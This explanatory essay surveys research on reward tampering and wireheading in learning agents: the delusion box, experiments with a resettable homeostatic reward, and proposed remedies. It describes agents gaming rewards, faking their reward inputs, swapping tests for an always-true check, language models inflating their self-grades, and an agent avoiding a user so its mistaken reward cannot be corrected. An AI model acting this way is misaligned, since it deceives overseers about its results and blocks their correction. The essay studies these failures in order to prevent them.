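An agent can exploit errors in a reward function, and it might also interfere with the mechanism that produces the reward. An agent that computes its own reward has easy access to that mechanism. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this interference reward tampering and distinguish it from "gaming" a badly chosen reward.

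| Failure | What the agent changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Only the world outside the reward mechanism | A boat in a racing game circles a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again while losing every race |
| Input tampering | The information that the reward function receives | A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS that makes it seem to have arrived, and stops driving |
| Function tampering | The rule that turns information into reward | A program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests replaces the tests with a line that always returns "true" |

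The boat is a real agent that Amodei and Clark trained in 2016. The car is hypothetical, and the coding example comes from *Reward Function Design*.

Researchers often call tampering "wireheading", after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat or sleep. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking because the remedies differ. A designer can address other reward hacking by specifying the reward better, but wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. They also observed that language models inflated the grades they gave their own work when those grades set their reward.

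### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that all of an agent's observations pass through. The agent can program the box to replace those observations with anything it likes. They asked which of four idealised agents, each able to reason about every computable environment, would use the box after discovering it.

- A *reward seeker* sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 for ever. If it expects an average reward of 0.6 without the box, it starts using the box, at the latest, once it is 1/(2 − 0.6) ≈ 71% sure that the box exists.
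- A *goal seeker* has a goal defined by what it observes, so it makes the box display those observations. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If faking success takes three steps and real success takes ten, a probability just above 2³⁻¹⁰ = 1/128 that the box exists is enough.
- A *prediction seeker* makes the box produce a simple sequence that it can always predict.
- A *knowledge seeker* avoids constant use of the box. It wrote the box's program, so the output teaches it nothing about the world behind the box.

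A reward seeker that tampers with its input can still be active. It only has to fake the reward part of that input, so it can still see what is going on around it. If the environment can damage its code, the agent also has a reason to pay attention to its surroundings. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some further assumptions, the ideal reward seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

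Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that these arguments are not complete proofs. They also treat the environment as a deterministic program. In a world with truly random events, a knowledge seeker could get stuck observing those events, like the agent that rolls a die forever.

### Learning to see what pays

Byrnes has raised a version of the problem in which the distortion happens in perception, so no box is needed. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for seeing an ocean and 0.2 for seeing a car park, and the same reward trains the network that interprets its camera images. The agent gets 0.8 more reward if it interprets a car park as an ocean, so with enough training it would see oceans everywhere.

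An agent can gain reward by misinterpreting its sensory input only if the reward depends on that interpretation. If a separate mechanism detects juice on the tongue, mistaking a lamp for juice brings no reward. The risk is greater for agents that compute reward from learned perception, for example by measuring how close a camera image is to a picture of the goal.

Training perception by prediction avoids the problem. An agent that interprets the car park as an ocean will expect waves, but will see parked cars when it looks again. The error counts against the interpretation, however pleasant it was. Prediction errors also carry more information than a reward, because they show which parts of the predicted image were wrong.

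Byrnes first thought that the brain's wiring supported such a separation, because the basal ganglia send signals to the frontal lobe, which handles plans and movements, but not to sensory areas. He later acknowledged at least one exception, the inferotemporal cortex, which helps recognise objects.

Reward can also affect perception through attention. In one experiment that Byrnes discusses, macaques looked at dots whose colour indicated how much reward they would get, and activity in the primary visual cortex varied with the reward. This effect took about as long to appear as attention effects do, and neurons that responded strongly to reward also responded strongly to attention. Byrnes concludes that reward directs attention, and that the visual system learns faster from whatever the animal attends to. This can sharpen perception where it matters. Experienced nurses, for instance, can spot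 infections in premature babies from signs they struggle to describe.

Training an agent's perception by prediction does not fully prevent it from manipulating its reward, because the agent still chooses what to observe. Someone who never opens her bank statements gets no prediction errors from them. Similarly, the perception system would have no errors to correct if a delusion box showed it a still picture of the sea.

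### A reward with a ceiling

In the preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether ordinary learning agents fail when they can tamper with a homeostatic reward. Such a reward might seem safe because the total reduction in drive can never exceed the starting drive.

The agents had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew at every step. Drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and the agent received reward when drive fell. It also received a reward of nearly 1 for finishing the task quickly. In the first task, DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it had to unlock a door with a key and pick up a ball.

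In some runs, an action that normally did nothing reset all three needs to zero. This is input tampering, because the needs are inputs to the reward function. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the agent learned the task. "Rescaling" means that the training algorithm, PPO, estimates how much better each action was than expected, then converts the estimates in each batch to a common scale.

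| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Solved without reset action | Solved with reset action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 | 0 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 | 1 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 | 0 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, adding the reset action reduced the number of successful runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80.

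Tampering did not yield more reward than solving the task. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75. An agent that resets its needs on the first step gets the 0.75 immediately and can still walk to the goal. On a 17-step route in DoorKey with slow-growing needs, each need climbs back to about 0.1 at most, which lowers the reward by no more than about 0.03. The task reward is about 0.98, so the total is about 1.70.

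After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. In every layout, the best route that reset the needs once or twice and then finished the task was worth at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7.

The agents therefore failed because they had not learned the task, and their choices were still close to random after two million steps of training. In DoorKey, they picked up the key in most episodes (73–92%) but opened the door in just 14–17% of them. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would reset its needs on 14% of steps. The trained agents did so on 6% to 27% of steps, and less often than chance in two of the four settings. Metoyer calls the result wireheading but accepts that it is safer to say the agents failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper.

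Metoyer suggests that random resets already collect almost all of the 0.75, and that frequent small rewards for relief then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps, but very few learned to reach it reliably. This fits the explanation, which Metoyer has not tested directly. The noisy television distracted curious agents similarly, although its reward had no upper limit.

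### Putting a price on tampering

Metoyer then charged the agent for each reset, using DoorKey with slow-growing needs and rescaling.

| Cost per reset | Runs solved, out of 20 | Share of steps spent resetting (median) | Steps per episode (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 | 0% | 22 |

A penalty of 0.1 for using the reset action was enough for every agent to learn the task, though more slowly than without the action. On a smaller, simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset when the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what penalty is needed for learning to recover.

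With the task reward alone, 11 of 20 agents solved DoorKey in this setting. All 20 solved it with the homeostatic reward added, but only 1 did when the agents could also reset that reward freely.

Some agents also gamed the reward without using the reset, by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. With rescaling, no DoorKey agent did this persistently when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. This was a poor strategy because the other two needs stayed high. No agent did this persistently in KeyCorridor.

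Nine of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses were not supported. Metoyer had expected only about 3 of 20 agents to solve DoorKey at a cost of 0.1, and expected key-dropping to appear in KeyCorridor too. A formula meant to predict which agents would drop the key repeatedly also failed. Metoyer wrote down the predictions before each round, but outsiders can't verify the dates.

The results come from two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, which could matter a great deal because the agents stayed close to random. The reset was also always within reach, which might not be true in a real system. The experiments show that a ceiling can remove the incentive to abandon a task without ensuring that an agent learns it.

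### Judging plans by the present reward function

One way to discourage function tampering is to have the agent predict each plan's outcome and score that outcome with its current reward function. A plan to install a function that always returns the maximum reward then gets no credit for the rewards that function would return. Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007.

Everitt and colleagues analyse the idea in a small grid world. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks out, but its reward function starts with the signs reversed, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the function. Stepping on either of two special tiles flips the sign of one of the rewards.

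| How the agent judges its plans | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Flips the diamond reward to +1, then gathers rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, allowing for how a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring the possibility of change | Lets the user correct it, and gathers diamonds |
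| By the function the user intends, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |

The second agent does not tamper with its reward function, but it also protects the mistake in it. The third accepts correction, but does not try to protect its reward function from accidental changes. The fourth seeks correction, but its designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and a wrong assumption could lead the agent to ignore a valid correction.

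These results also depend on the reward function being private. If others could see it, an agent might change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. An analysis of the best policy also may not describe what a trained agent does, because agents usually judge complex plans with a learned value function.

Input tampering needs a different remedy, because a fixed reward function can still receive false information. Hibbard proposes computing reward from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, its model can still represent that no diamond is there. The model has to be accurate, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that agents with bad models face simpler dangers anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

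The reward function must also interpret the model correctly. If (0.9, 0.1) means "probably a diamond" before retraining and "probably a rock" afterwards, the same reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. The remedy also fails if reward has distorted the agent's perception, because the agent would then believe the imaginary diamond is real.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx (2026) gives a more radical reply in *Evidentialism about Reward*. He argues that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and pursue, and that the signals themselves were never what an agent should maximise. He compares them to retinal signals, which help us judge an object's distance but are not the distance itself. He offers this as an alternative to both the nativist and the goal-based views of reward. On his account, a manufactured reward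 signal is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and an agent that knows the signal's origin can disregard it.

Temporal-difference learning still works on this view if the signal is right on average:

average of o, given s, a and s′ = u(s, a, s′)

Here o is the reward signal and u is the basic value of moving from situation s to s′ by action a. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 0.6 and produces a signal of 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The errors cancel, so the agent's estimate converges on 0.6 if it keeps a separate estimate for each situation and has enough experience of each.

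If the signal is consistently too high or too low, the estimate converges on the wrong value. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. If sweets have a basic value of 0.2 and always produce a signal of 0.9, the agent learns to value them at 0.9, and eating more of them won't correct the mistake.

Wireheading violates the condition because the button produces a signal of 1 but has no basic value. Temporal-difference learning alone would teach the agent that pressing the button is worth 1. To resist it, the agent also has to reason about where the signal comes from. De Font-Reaulx thinks people can do this, as when someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. But knowing the source isn't always enough. People with electrodes in their brains have shown effects like those seen in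 the lever-pressing rats, even though they presumably knew about the electrodes.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already studied the problem formally in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every situation has a true reward, but the agent observes a reward that may be corrupt. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward.

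If there are no limits on how rewards can be corrupted, the robot can't know whether the shower is bad and baking cakes is good, or the reverse, because for every set of true rewards, an opposite set could produce the same observations. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every policy's regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

Treating reward as evidence does not solve this by itself. Even if the agent knows that only a few situations are corrupt and many others are good, it may not be able to tell them apart. In some cases covered by the proof, there are ten suspect situations, and both a reward maximiser and an agent that treats reward as evidence end up missing 0.9 of a possible 1 in true reward per step. When good situations greatly outnumber corrupt ones, choosing at random among those with high observed reward can reduce the risk.

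Another remedy is to let the agent learn about a situation without being in it. Suppose the robot can observe the shower's reward from the shower, the kitchen and the hall, and knows that at most one of these places corrupts its observations. If it observes a reward of 1 from the shower and 0 from the other two, the true reward must be 0. An agent can learn a situation's true reward if it can observe that situation from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt. The calorie label on the doughnut helps in the same way, because the buyer can read it without tasting any sugar.

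This works when the corruption depends on where the agent is, as with a faulty sensor in the shower. But if the person who evaluates the shower is wrong about it, the robot will receive the same wrong evaluation in every room.
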